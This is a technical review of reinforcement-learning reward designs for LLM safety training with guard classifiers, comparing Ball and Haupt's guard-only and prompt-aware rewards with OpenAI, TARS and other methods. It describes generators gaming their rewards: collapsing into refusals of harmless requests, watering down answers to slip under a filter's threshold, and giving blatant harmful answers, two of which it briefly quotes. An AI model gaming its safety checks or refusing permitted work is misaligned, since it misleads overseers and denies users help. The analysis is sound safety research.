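| Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning on: none | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
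| Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

Guard-only training led to refusal in both modes, but the generator did not refuse every request. It lost only one or two points on Arena-Hard, where a generator that always refused would win almost nothing. The 0.5B model collapsed more broadly and stopped answering ordinary questions too, even though Ball and Haupt had included 3,000 of them in its training.

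After hybrid training, the generator refused less often on a test where nine in ten prompts were harmful. Most of its responses were still safe, so it must have learned to answer harmful requests with something harmless, such as advice or a safer alternative. Its Arena-Hard results improved with reasoning on and off. The clearest decline was on the science questions with reasoning on, where its score fell from 55.9 to 51.2. The Qwen Team describes the hybrid-trained model as retaining high general capability, which is fair for most of the tests but overstates its performance on the science questions.

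The hybrid-trained generator's measured safety depends on the judge. With reasoning off, WildGuard rated 1.9% of its responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. Before training, the judges disagreed by a smaller factor, with WildGuard rating 35.3% of responses unsafe and Qwen3-235B 52.5%. Training may have removed the unsafe responses that guard models detect and left many of those they miss. Alternatively, the remaining cases may be borderline, and Qwen3-235B may apply a stricter standard to them. The hybrid reward formula mentions "unsafe" responses but does not specify how it treats controversial ones. If the −10 cap does not apply to those, training could have encouraged the generator to write them.

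### What each guard-only reward fails to penalise

Neither guard-only reward measures whether an answer is useful, so a refusal earns the maximum score or close to it. Both also train the generator to follow the classifier's confident mistakes.

The two rewards treat borderline responses differently. A generator could satisfy the Qwen Team's reward by watering down a dangerous answer until its label changed. Under Ball and Haupt's reward, a response that scores 0.45 gets only 0.05, so watering down an answer is one of the generator's worst options. This is an advantage of their design, although Qwen3-4B never needed to water down its answers because refusing was easier.

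The drawback is at the other end of the scale, where a response that scores 0.98 earns 0.48 from Ball and Haupt's reward and nothing from the Qwen Team's. If a generator already answers some dangerous request with text that scores between 0.7 and 0.95, guard-only training pushes the score towards 0.95 and relies on the filter to catch the result. A group of eight responses split evenly between scores of 0.05 and 0.95 produces no training signal, because all eight earn 0.45.

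We can't tell from the published scores how often guard-only training made a generator's text worse, because a blocked response counts as harmless whatever it contains. The drop in helpfulness on harmful questions could come from more refusals or more blocked responses. For the larger generators, refusals and safe answers seem likelier, since the filter blocked relatively few of their responses before training and most of their text scored closer to zero than to the other extreme. But the reward doesn't favour zero, so the direction depends on what the generator writes before training. With their prompt-aware reward, Ball and Haupt tried to make it depend on the user's request instead.

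## Why did the prompt-aware reward make the system worse?

Ball and Haupt reasoned that an openly harmful answer would be easier for the filter to catch than a subtle one. Under their prompt-aware reward, the generator therefore earns more for safe-looking responses to safe prompts, and more for dangerous-looking responses to unsafe prompts:

$$R''(x,y)=\operatorname{sgn}\big(t_p(x)-0.5\big)\,\big(t(x,y)-0.5\big)$$

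The sgn term is +1 if the prompt's own score is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. After this training, average helpfulness was 0.22 to 0.25 points lower for all four generators. Average harmfulness was 0.09 to 0.13 points higher for the three larger ones and unchanged for the 0.5B model.

The generators lost almost the same amount of helpfulness, but on different kinds of prompts. The three larger ones lost about half a point on jailbreak prompts and little on harmless ones. The 0.5B model lost 0.62 points on harmless prompts and hardly changed on jailbreaks, so an explanation that fits the larger generators may not fit the smallest.

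Ball and Haupt offer two explanations. The first is that the reward made refusals rarer, and the filter missed some of the harmful answers that replaced them. The second is that the filter blocked more responses overall, which lowered the helpfulness scores. They didn't test these explanations separately, and no outside group seems to have published a replication or review of the experiment. Several other explanations follow from the design of the reward, and some of them can be checked against the published figures.

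### The reward penalises refusals

The guard-only reward, |t − 0.5|, equals sgn(t − 0.5)(t − 0.5). The prompt-aware reward differs only in taking its sign from the prompt's label instead of the response's label. The two rewards are therefore equal when the labels agree and negatives of each other when they disagree.

| Prompt label | Response | Score t | Guard-only reward | Prompt-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
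| Safe | Ordinary answer | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Safe | Advice to steal a tiger | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Unsafe | Refusal | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Unsafe | Blatantly harmful answer | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The tiger row is an improvement, because a generator shouldn't answer an innocent question with advice to commit a crime. But the generator's earlier safety training was meant to make it refuse dangerous requests, and the prompt-aware reward gives such a refusal almost the lowest possible value.

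Suppose the generator samples eight responses to a request for bomb-making instructions. Seven are refusals that score 0.05, and one is a blatant answer that scores 0.95. Under the guard-only reward, all eight earn 0.45 and every advantage is zero. Under the prompt-aware reward, the refusals earn −0.45 and the blatant answer earns 0.45. These rewards have a mean of about −0.34 and a standard deviation of about 0.30, so each refusal gets an advantage of about −0.38 and the blatant answer gets +2.65.

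The pressure toward harmful answers doesn't weaken as they become more common. With four refusals and four blatant answers, each refusal gets an advantage of −1 and each blatant answer gets +1. With one refusal and seven blatant answers, the refusal gets −2.65. Only the KL penalty in the objective counteracts this pressure, and it has to do so on every prompt the classifier labels unsafe.

The same problem occurs even if the generator never samples a blatant answer. If seven refusals score 0.02 and an eighth scores 0.04, perhaps because it repeats more of the request, the eighth also gets +2.65, whereas the guard-only reward would give it −2.65.

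That last example depends on how the trainer scales the advantage. *GRPO trainer*, a guide to the training library TRL, lists three options: dividing by the group's standard deviation (the default), dividing by the whole batch's, or not dividing at all. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites research that found the batch version more robust. Without any division, the refusal that scores 0.04 would get an advantage of only about 0.02, while the blatant answer in the earlier example would still get 0.79. Ball and Haupt cite TRL but don't say clearly which setting they used. The setting affects how strongly training favours slightly worse refusals, but training favours blatant answers over refusals under all three.

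The October 2025 version of the paper says that the reward actively trains refusal away. The revised version says only that the reward "seems to reduce" refusal. This caution is reasonable because Ball and Haupt read sample outputs but report no refusal rates.

The counts of blocked responses are the best evidence that the generators' behaviour changed in this direction. On 1,000 test prompts, the filter blocked 33 responses from the 14B model before training and 305 afterwards. For the other three generators, the count rose by between 234 and 272. The filter almost never blocks a refusal, so at least that many responses from each generator went from looking safe to looking unsafe.

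Some of the lost responses may not have been refusals. The untrained 14B system averaged 2.89 for helpfulness on harmful questions, close to the 3 that a helpful alternative earns. Some of those points came from harmful answers, which the judge can also rate as helpful. But average harmfulness was 0.33, so at most a third of the responses were harmful. Even if all of those scored 4 for helpfulness, the harmless responses must have averaged about 2.3. Many of them were therefore more useful than a refusal, but the prompt-aware reward penalised them as heavily as refusals.

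### The filter missed some of the new harmful answers

For example, a generator might get 100 dangerous requests and write 10 harmful answers. If the filter misses 20% of them, 2 reach users. After training, the generator writes 60 harmful answers, but they are so blatant that the filter misses only 5%. Now 3 reach users, so the system is more dangerous even though the filter's miss rate is a quarter of what it was.

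The number of harmful answers that reach users is the number written multiplied by the share that the filter misses. If training makes harmful answers six times as common, fewer reach users only if the miss rate falls to less than a sixth of what it was, which in the example means from 20% to below 3.3%. Llama Guard 2 missed more than 3.3% on Meta's own tests, even for violent crimes.

Ball and Haupt give this explanation, and their figures support it, though the figures also suggest that the original idea was half right. The table below compares the judge's total harmfulness score across the test set with the number of blocked responses, assuming that each type of prompt makes up a third of the set. The totals are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

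| Generator | Blocked responses | Total harmfulness that got through | Harmfulness per blocked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 178 → 417 | 270 → 350 | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 → 360 | 240 → 380 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 → 289 | 70 → 190 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33 → 305 | 180 → 340 | 5.4 → 1.1 |

For every generator, less harm got through per response the filter blocked. We would expect this if the new harmful answers were easier to catch, but it doesn't prove they were, because some blocked responses may have been harmless, and a harm total of 3 could mean one very harmful answer or three mildly harmful ones. There were so many more harmful answers that the total harm that got through still rose by about 30% to 180%.

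The total also rose for the 0.5B model, whose published average didn't change. Its harmfulness rose from 0.35 to 0.65 on harmful questions but fell from 0.43 to 0.37 on jailbreak prompts. The two changes cancel in the published average because it gives jailbreak prompts much more weight. Weighted equally, the scores show that all four systems became more harmful.

The revised paper quotes two harmful responses that passed the filter, both from the trained 14B model. One opens with an apology for having to provide the information, then promises a list of illegal online communities and instructions for joining them anonymously. The other begins "Of course, I'd be delighted to help you cheat on your math exam!" and ends by warning that cheating is wrong and wishing the user good luck.

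Openly harmful answers are easier to catch only when the classifier's policy covers the harm. The exam answer is very explicit, but cheating on an exam doesn't fit neatly into any of Llama Guard 2's eleven hazard categories, so making the answer even more explicit might not raise its score. The judge is instructed to rate the likelihood and severity of any harm, whether or not it falls into those categories. Some of the measured harm may therefore be of a kind this filter wasn't meant to block.

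The two examples show that harmful answers got through. But Ball and Haupt don't show how the untrained 14B model answered the same prompts, so we can't tell whether training caused these particular answers.

### How much of the lost helpfulness comes from the scoring rule?

Ball and Haupt score a blocked response one point lower for helpfulness than a refusal that explains the danger, although in both cases the user asked for something dangerous and didn't get it. Part of the measured loss may therefore reflect this scoring more than any loss of useful answers.

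The extra blocking can explain much of the lost helpfulness only if it happened on jailbreak prompts, because that is where the larger generators became less helpful. For the 14B model, a lot of it did. After training, the model's average score on harmful questions was 2.89. Blocked responses score 1 and no response can score above 4, so the filter blocked at most 37% of its responses to those questions. By the same reasoning, it blocked at most about 15% of responses to harmless prompts. That is at most about 170 of the 305 blocked responses, so at least 130 were responses to jailbreak prompts, or 40% of all responses to those prompts. Before training, the filter blocked only 33 responses in the whole test set.

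The 14B model's helpfulness on jailbreak prompts fell by 0.48. If 48% of its responses had changed from an explanation worth 2 points to a blocked answer worth 1, that would account for the entire fall. The counts are consistent with this, but also with other changes. Some blocked responses may have replaced helpful alternatives worth 3, and some harmful answers that got through may have scored 4 and offset part of the loss.

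The same mixture probably explains why helpfulness on harmful questions hardly changed (−0.10 to +0.12), while harmfulness on those questions rose by 0.23 to 0.32 for every generator. Harmful answers that got through the filter could earn high helpfulness scores, which would have made up for the answers it blocked. The stable helpfulness score therefore doesn't show that the system kept working well.

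A fixed refusal can still be a loss to the user. Someone who asks about methods of self-harm may be much better off with a response that takes them seriously and suggests where to find help. But the difference matters very little for a user who wants instructions for a crime. The half-point fall on jailbreak prompts combines these cases and probably makes the larger generators look less useful than they were.

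The scoring rule for harmfulness, by contrast, favors a reward that leads to more blocking, because blocked responses count as harmless. Harmfulness rose anyway, so the increase is a more reliable sign of failure than the drop in helpfulness.

None of this explains why the 0.5B model lost 0.62 points on harmless prompts. The users who sent those prompts wanted ordinary answers, and the lower score means they got worse ones.

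### Did the classifier mislabel the prompts?

The prompt's label alone determines the direction of the reward, so a wrong label reverses it. Ball and Haupt write only that they "assume we have a prompt safety classifier". They don't name the classifier, measure how often it was wrong, or suggest mislabelling as a cause.

The prompt classifier's two possible mistakes have opposite effects. If it labels a harmless prompt unsafe, training favours the most dangerous-looking answer. If it labels a dangerous prompt safe, the reward becomes 0.5 − t, which has the same effect as the rejection-minimising reward, −t, and refusals score well again. Missing every dangerous prompt would have turned the whole experiment into training on −t, so better detection of dangerous prompts could have made this system worse.

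Jailbreak prompts are worded to disguise or excuse a dangerous request, so a classifier might miss them more often than plain harmful questions. If it did, we would expect harmfulness to rise less on jailbreak prompts, as it did for the three larger generators. Their harmfulness rose by 0.13 to 0.19 on jailbreaks and by 0.23 to 0.32 on harmful questions. But heavier blocking of jailbreak responses would produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that the labels were wrong.

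False alarms on harmless prompts are the more worrying mistake. At Llama Guard 2's false positive rate of 4.0%, the classifier would have mislabelled about 120 of the 3,000 harmless training prompts, though the true number may be lower because most of them are ordinary instructions. The sharp cut-off adds to the problem, because a prompt that scores 0.49 and one that scores 0.51 may be almost identical, but a response that scores 0.05 gets a reward of 0.45 for the first and −0.45 for the second.

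Bad labels alone can't explain why the 0.5B model lost 0.62 points on harmless prompts. All four generators presumably trained with the same labels, yet the 7B model gained 0.12 points, Gemma gained 0.11, and the 14B model lost 0.02. At most, the 0.5B model was unusually sensitive to bad labels.

The 0.5B model also did badly on harmless prompts when trained without prompt labels. Guard-only training lowered its score on them by 1.90 points, about three times the drop under prompt-aware training. When a harmless prompt is labelled correctly and every response passes the filter, the two rewards produce identical advantages, so the same drift towards refusal can occur under both. The prompt-aware reward also penalises refusals on dangerous prompts. This penalty made the larger generators dangerous, but it may have kept the smallest one from refusing nearly everything. The 0.5B model's overall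 helpfulness was 1.88 after prompt-aware training and 1.40 after guard-only training.

The loss may also have happened because the 0.5B model couldn't tell the two kinds of prompt apart and started writing unsafe text in reply to harmless requests. If the filter blocked an additional 29% of its responses to harmless prompts, and those would otherwise have earned the average score, that would account for the whole 0.62-point loss. Counting refusals and blocked responses separately for each type of prompt would show whether this happened, but Ball and Haupt report only the total number blocked.

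### Could responses have stopped near the threshold?

Ball and Haupt designed the guard-only reward to be lowest at the filter's threshold. On unsafe prompts, the prompt-aware reward instead rises with t throughout. If a refusal that scores 0.05 turns into a half-answer that scores 0.45, the guard-only reward falls by 0.40, while the prompt-aware reward rises by 0.40.

The prompt-aware reward conflicts with the theory that motivated the method. According to Theorem 1, a lower score is always better for the system when a response is below the threshold, but on unsafe prompts the reward ranks those responses in the opposite order. It also recreates the problem that the paper attributes to −t, but in the opposite direction. A generator that starts with mostly safe responses has to raise their scores to get more reward, and any responses that stop just short of 0.5 will reach the user.

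A single pass through the prompts was short enough for this to happen. The classifier was also often given only the start of a response, so an eager opening may have been a quick way to raise the score. The exam answer opens this way, although Ball and Haupt don't report its score.

Still, this reward doesn't favor stopping at a score of 0.45, and neither does −t. If a group contains a response that scores 0.95, that response gets a larger advantage than one that scores 0.45. Blocking also increased, which shows that a great many responses did cross the threshold. Some probably stayed below it and may have done disproportionate harm, but we can't tell how many, because Ball and Haupt report the distribution of scores for the base models and for generators trained with the full reward, but not for these generators.

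### Did harmful behaviour spread to harmless prompts?

The results for the four larger generators suggest that learning to give dangerous answers to some prompts doesn't lead a generator to give them to harmless ones, and Ball and Haupt don't propose that it does. After training, each generator's average harmfulness on harmless prompts was between 0.00 and 0.02, so at most 2% of its responses can have been even slightly harmful.

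Those scores leave out anything the filter blocked. If a generator had begun to write openly dangerous replies to harmless questions, the filter would have blocked most of them and helpfulness would have fallen. The 7B model and Gemma became more helpful on these prompts and the 14B model stayed about the same, so it is unlikely that the filter blocked many such replies from these three models. The 0.5B model's low harmfulness score doesn't rule out such replies.

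The harmless prompts were also an easy test, because most were everyday instructions that offer little opportunity for a harmful answer. Questions about medication doses or requests for a violent scene in a novel would better test whether the behaviour spreads. Dangerous prompts that the classifier labels safe would be an even better test, since the generator never earned a reward for answering them harmfully. The published results don't separate those prompts from the rest.

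### Was the prompt information to blame, or the reversed reward?

Ball and Haupt conclude in their discussion that "prompt-aware rewards do not improve, but hurt system performance". Their experiment supports that conclusion for one reward. It compares a system that ignores the prompt's label with one that uses the label to reverse the reward. The prompt-aware system therefore differs in two ways: it has more information, and it penalises safe responses to dangerous requests.

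The results suggest that the reversal caused the harm. In the eight-response example, harmful answers become more likely because the sign is flipped, which a developer could do without knowing anything about the prompt. The three larger generators also got worse almost entirely on dangerous prompts, where the reward favoured unsafe answers. On harmless prompts, where the label was equally available but the reward still favoured safe answers, they did as well as before or slightly better. The 0.5B model was the only exception, and it had already failed on harmless prompts under the guard-only reward.

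Two more training runs could separate the causes. The first would reverse the reward on randomly chosen prompts, regardless of their labels, in the same number as the classifier called unsafe. If harmfulness rose again, the reversal would be enough to explain it. The second would use the guard-only reward on unsafe prompts and 0.5 − t on safe ones. This would still use the label and still penalise the advice to steal a tiger, but it would never penalise refusing a dangerous request.

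Ball and Haupt report neither run. They also didn't combine the prompt-aware reward with the reward model, which had kept the 0.5B model from collapsing and might have favoured cautious answers to dangerous requests. In the abstract on the ICML page, they say that ablations across "reward designs" show their approach is robust, but in this ablation, reversing the reward on dangerous prompts was enough to make the system more harmful than it was before training. The ablation doesn't show whether a generator would benefit from a reward that used the prompt's label and still favoured safe answers.

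## Do other ways of using the prompt in training work better?

Ball and Haupt's prompt-aware reward used the prompt's label to decide whether unsafe text was good or bad. Other developers have used a label to choose between two good behaviours, refusing a dangerous request and answering a harmless one. Their generators became safer and still answered most harmless requests. Most of these studies changed several things at once, so it is less clear that the label caused these results. In the one ablation that comes close to isolating the label's effect, a single reward for all prompts did about as well.

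### A different ideal response for each kind of request

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an early design of this kind. A moderation model labels each request with the type of response it should get. A request for criminal instructions should get a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and says the model can't help. A question about methods of suicide should get a soft refusal, which declines but acknowledges how the person feels. Other requests, including harmless ones that sound alarming, should get an answer.

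For requests labeled as needing a hard refusal, the reward ranks a polite refusal first, a judgmental one second and compliance last. For requests labeled as needing an answer, it ranks a helpful answer first and a refusal last.

To compute the reward, a second language model reads the prompt and the response and grades about twenty simple statements, such as whether the response contains an apology. The total reward is

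$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where p is the prompt, c is the response, and R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is the grader's probability that a statement is true, and wᵢ is the weight on that statement.

Mu and colleagues fit the safety weights to pairs of responses in which the rules rank a above b. Each pair adds max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a)) to the loss, and this term is zero only when a scores at least 1 point higher than b. The weights therefore adjust to the reward model's scale, unlike the safety term in Ball and Haupt's full reward.

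Grader quality matters most on harmless requests. With the largest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard-refusal prompts and 1.52% for prompts that should be answered. With the smallest grader, those rates were 5.18% and 32.67%. In a separate set of training runs, generators also refused fewer harmless requests as the grader got larger.

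The main experiment compared three generators of roughly GPT-4's size. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also learned from human rankings of responses to safety-related prompts, and one used the rules. The table gives the percentage of responses without disallowed content and the percentage of harmless requests that the generator didn't refuse.

| Training | Safe (human judges) | Not over-refused (human judges) | Safe (automatic) | Not over-refused (automatic) |
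|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64 | 98.13 | 86.98 | 97.84 |
| With human safety data | 100.00 | 84.70 | 99.04 | 84.40 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27 | 97.01 | 93.95 | 94.95 |

The generator trained with the rules best balanced safety with answering acceptable requests, but it was not the safest. By the automatic measure, about 6% of its responses contained disallowed content, compared with 1% for the generator trained on human safety data. But the generator trained on human safety data refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, including a question about the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

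Mu and colleagues combine safety and over-refusal, weighted equally, into an F1 score. In the human evaluation, the generator trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and the one with no safety data scored 95.8, a gap slightly larger than its margin of error. The generator trained on human safety data scored lowest, at 91.7. A developer who worries more about dangerous answers than about unnecessary refusals would rank the three differently.

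A failed run suggests how explicit labels could help. The team's first reward model trained on human safety data led the generator to refuse every harmless prompt in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the reward model's training data included an example of a bad refusal, so the model scored refusals almost as highly as good answers. Under the rules, the generator loses reward whenever it refuses a request labelled harmless.

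The generator performed well on test prompts that researchers had labelled by hand, even though the moderation model's training labels were imperfect. People agreed with 85% of its "answer" labels, 90% of its "hard refusal" labels and 96% of its "soft refusal" labels. Given the number of prompts in each group, people would have changed the label on about one training prompt in eight.

These results don't isolate the effect of the label. The human annotators also knew which requests called for a refusal, so the experiment mainly compares explicit rules with a reward model that had to learn the rules from rankings.

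### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

TARS, the method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, uses the label to choose who does the scoring. On harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the answer for several kinds of harm, and only the highest of those scores, s, counts. On harmless prompts, a general reward model called GRM rates the answer, and the sigmoid function σ converts its rating to a number between 0 and 1:

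$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{harmful prompt, } s<0.1\\ 1-s & \text{harmful prompt, } s\ge 0.1\\ \sigma(\mathrm{GRM}) & \text{harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

The generator is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that reasons before it answers. A response gets no reward if it doesn't mark off its reasoning in the required format.

TARS also uses GRPO, so when all eight responses to a harmful prompt fall in the flat stretch below 0.1, they earn the same reward and the generator learns nothing from them. This prevents it from being trained on the trivial score differences that may have ruined Ball and Haupt's smallest generator. On harmless prompts, TARS doesn't use the safety score.

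When the team trained the generator on harmful prompts alone, it still collapsed into refusals despite the flat stretch. All safe text gets the same reward, and refusals are the easiest safe text to produce. If asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a generator could get the full reward by apologizing, leaving the response blank or saying that cocktails are sweet.

The team tried two remedies. One was TARS itself, which adds harmless prompts with their own reward. The other used GRM on the harmful prompts too, so that a single reward model scored everything. The team plotted how often the resulting generators withstood attacks against how often they answered harmless questions. The curves for the two remedies were close together, and combining the remedies gave a shifted but equivalent curve.

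The split reward's advantage was that it let the team make the generator more cautious than the single reward did, though the generator also refused more often. The paper also says that the split "results in a better safety-refusal trade-off", but this ablation shows only that it gives a wider choice of trade-offs.

One likely reason is that GRM reads the prompt along with the answer, so it already has the information the label summarises. Ball and Haupt's results fit this, since training on a reward model alone made their two larger Qwen generators about as safe as training on the classifier's score. A label should help most when the reward model is poor at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

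In the paper's other comparisons, TARS did better than ordinary fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning without reasoning. All three used the same prompts as TARS, and the last two used the same rewards, so these comparisons show the value of combining reasoning with reinforcement learning but don't test the label.

TARS also had unusually clean labels, because the team labeled each prompt by its source instead of using a classifier. The team took harmful prompts from collections of harmful requests or wrote them as attacks on the generator. The harmless prompts came from collections of ordinary requests and requests that only sound alarming, such as one for a tutorial on setting up a parody account of a public figure. Adding these alarming but harmless prompts reduced refusals without making the generator less safe.

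Several methods published in 2026 branch on the same distinction and differ mainly in how they discourage unnecessary refusals:

- *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-4o, one set of instructions for harmful prompts, which rewards refusal, and another for harmless prompts, which rewards a helpful answer.
- *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores harmless prompts with a separate reward model that looks for refusals. On harmful prompts, it pays more when the generator recognises the danger early in its reasoning.
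- *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards the generator for checking whether a harmless request is safe, concluding that it is, and then answering it.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model that scores each response for safety, utility and honesty. On harmless prompts, the reward uses the lowest score, so high safety can't make up for low utility. Suppose a refusal scores 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0 on the three, and a decent answer scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The refusal has the higher average (0.70 against 0.67), but the answer has the higher minimum (0.6 against 0.1). The method also applies its KL penalty only on harmless prompts, which leaves the generator free to change its behaviour on harmful ones.

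A label can also set how many points each behaviour earns. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context* (2026) gives a safe response to a harmful prompt 1.5 points. On a "sensitive" prompt, a safe response earns 0.5, and complying with the request earns another 1.0. If these points are added together, an unsafe answer that complies with a sensitive prompt earns 1.0, twice as much as a safe refusal. Mislabelling a dangerous prompt as sensitive would then produce the same kind of reversed reward that made Ball and Haupt's generators more harmful.

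### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that developers shouldn't train a generator to refuse or comply according to the apparent intent of the request. In their example, o3, an OpenAI model that had learned when to refuse, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave specific figures in response to the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was blunter.

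Better detection of intent would solve only part of this problem. A fireworks technician and someone building a bomb could send the same request, and no classifier that reads only the request can tell them apart. If the only options are to refuse or comply, the developer has to turn away the technician or help the bomb-maker. The same choice comes up in biology and computer security, where a general explanation may be harmless but a detailed procedure may be dangerous.

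OpenAI's alternative, which it used in GPT-5, rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy. One reward model gives each response a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, another gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a clear explanation and a useful alternative. A serious violation has an s of 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. The Qwen Team's hybrid reward does something similar by capping unsafe responses at −10. Ball and Haupt's full reward instead adds usefulness and safety together, so a very useful answer can earn a high reward even if it is unsafe.

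The table shows how the product ranks four responses to a dual-use request, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. The scores are invented.

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Overview within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The overview scores much higher than both complete instructions and a bare refusal. But an overview with slightly too much detail scores even higher, because its extra helpfulness outweighs a small loss of safety. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a safety model that gives much lower scores for even mild violations.

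The prompt still affects training. Both reward models take it as input, and its safety category, such as privacy or illicit activity, determines the policy that the response must follow. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, OpenAI's policy requires a refusal even when the information itself would be acceptable. The method does drop the assumption that the right response to a prompt is always either full compliance or a refusal.

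To test it, Yuan and colleagues trained two generators with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt. To report the results, they sorted the prompts by apparent intent, but the reward didn't use those labels.

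The safe-completion generator was safer than the other generator on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 4, the gains in helpfulness were small on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than one point on malicious prompts. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the other generator and about half a point more helpful.

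The large gain on malicious prompts doesn't mean that the generator did more of what malicious users asked. The scale works like Ball and Haupt's, so a refusal with safety advice or an alternative scores higher than a bare one. Training rewarded advice and alternatives, so the higher score is unsurprising, though users may well prefer such responses.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two generators on 2,000 prompts, many of them about illegal activity. They judged 90% of the safe-completion generator's responses safe, against 87% for the other. They found its response more helpful 53% of the time and the other's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion generator.

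When the safe-completion generator did break the policy, its violations tended to be less serious, as we'd expect from a reward that gives partial credit for a mild violation and none for a severe one. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, it was slightly less safe overall, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably minor.

This comparison is cleaner than most because the two generators differed only in their safety training. But both stages of that training differed. The safe-completion generator had already been trained on examples of partial answers and helpful refusals before the reinforcement learning, so the product reward may explain only part of the improvement. The team also graded the generators' responses without an external filter, which might block a careful overview that OpenAI's policy allows.

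Some users will get less help under this approach. A licensed technician asking the engineering version of the ignition question would have got more help from o3 than from GPT-5, which withheld the figures, recommended safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist.

Wording also remains a problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, and found that models can change their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. A model's average safety score can hide this inconsistency, because it doesn't show when the model answers one version unsafely and unnecessarily refuses another.

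### When the reward pays for refusing ambiguous requests

Training with correct labels can still produce the wrong behaviour. To show this, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward called R1 that depends on the request's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. They used it to train versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images.

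| Risk label | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The generator's reward is 1.5 higher for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it, whatever the image shows. A penalty of 0.01 per word widens this gap to 2.4 for a ten-word refusal and a hundred-word answer, because the refusal loses 0.1 and the answer loses 1.0.

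A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how often each generator was "reward hacking", which here includes refusing unnecessarily and giving generic answers that ignore the question. The team ran the experiment with and without ambiguous requests, and repeated it with a second reward, R2. Under R2, refusing an ambiguous request scores −0.2 and answering it still scores +0.5. R2 also halves the weight of these scores and rewards words that match a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of responses the judge counted as hacking.

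| Reward and requests | 2B generator | 4B generator |
|---|---|---|
| R1, clear-cut requests only | 42.6 | 33.2 |
| R1, with ambiguous requests | 48.1 | 39.3 |
| R2, clear-cut requests only | 25.5 | 16.6 |
| R2, with ambiguous requests | 30.6 | 19.9 |

Hacking rose when the team added ambiguous requests, and so did refusals, especially under R1. Yao and colleagues blame the design of the reward more than the difficulty of the requests. The +2.0 bonus for refusing probably contributed, but it can't explain most of the hacking. With only clear-cut requests, no prompt was labeled ambiguous, so the bonus never applied, yet the 2B generator was already hacking 42.6% of the time.

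The word penalty may explain more. R1 doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a short, generic answer to a harmless question gets the full +1.5 and a smaller word penalty than a good answer. If all eight responses in a group answer the question, their rewards differ almost only because of length, and GRPO magnifies that difference.

The results for R2 are also inconclusive. R2 removed the bonus for refusing, but adding ambiguous requests still raised hacking by 5.1 points for the 2B generator, nearly as much as the 5.5 points under R1. For the 4B generator, the rise was 3.3 points, compared with 6.1 under R1. The team also added ambiguous requests to the test set each time, so part of every increase may reflect harder questions.

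The experiment still shows a risk of adding a third label. Labeling a request "ambiguous" doesn't determine which response is best, so the developer has to decide that separately. R1 shows how easily the choice of a few numbers can turn uncertainty into a preference for refusal.

### Sending flagged prompts to a safer version of the model

A developer can also keep the label out of the reward and use it to choose which version of the generator answers. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B for safety with a LoRA adapter, which a developer can switch on or off. With the adapter on, the share of unsafe answers to a set of harmful prompts fell from 50% to 3%, but the generator's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell too.

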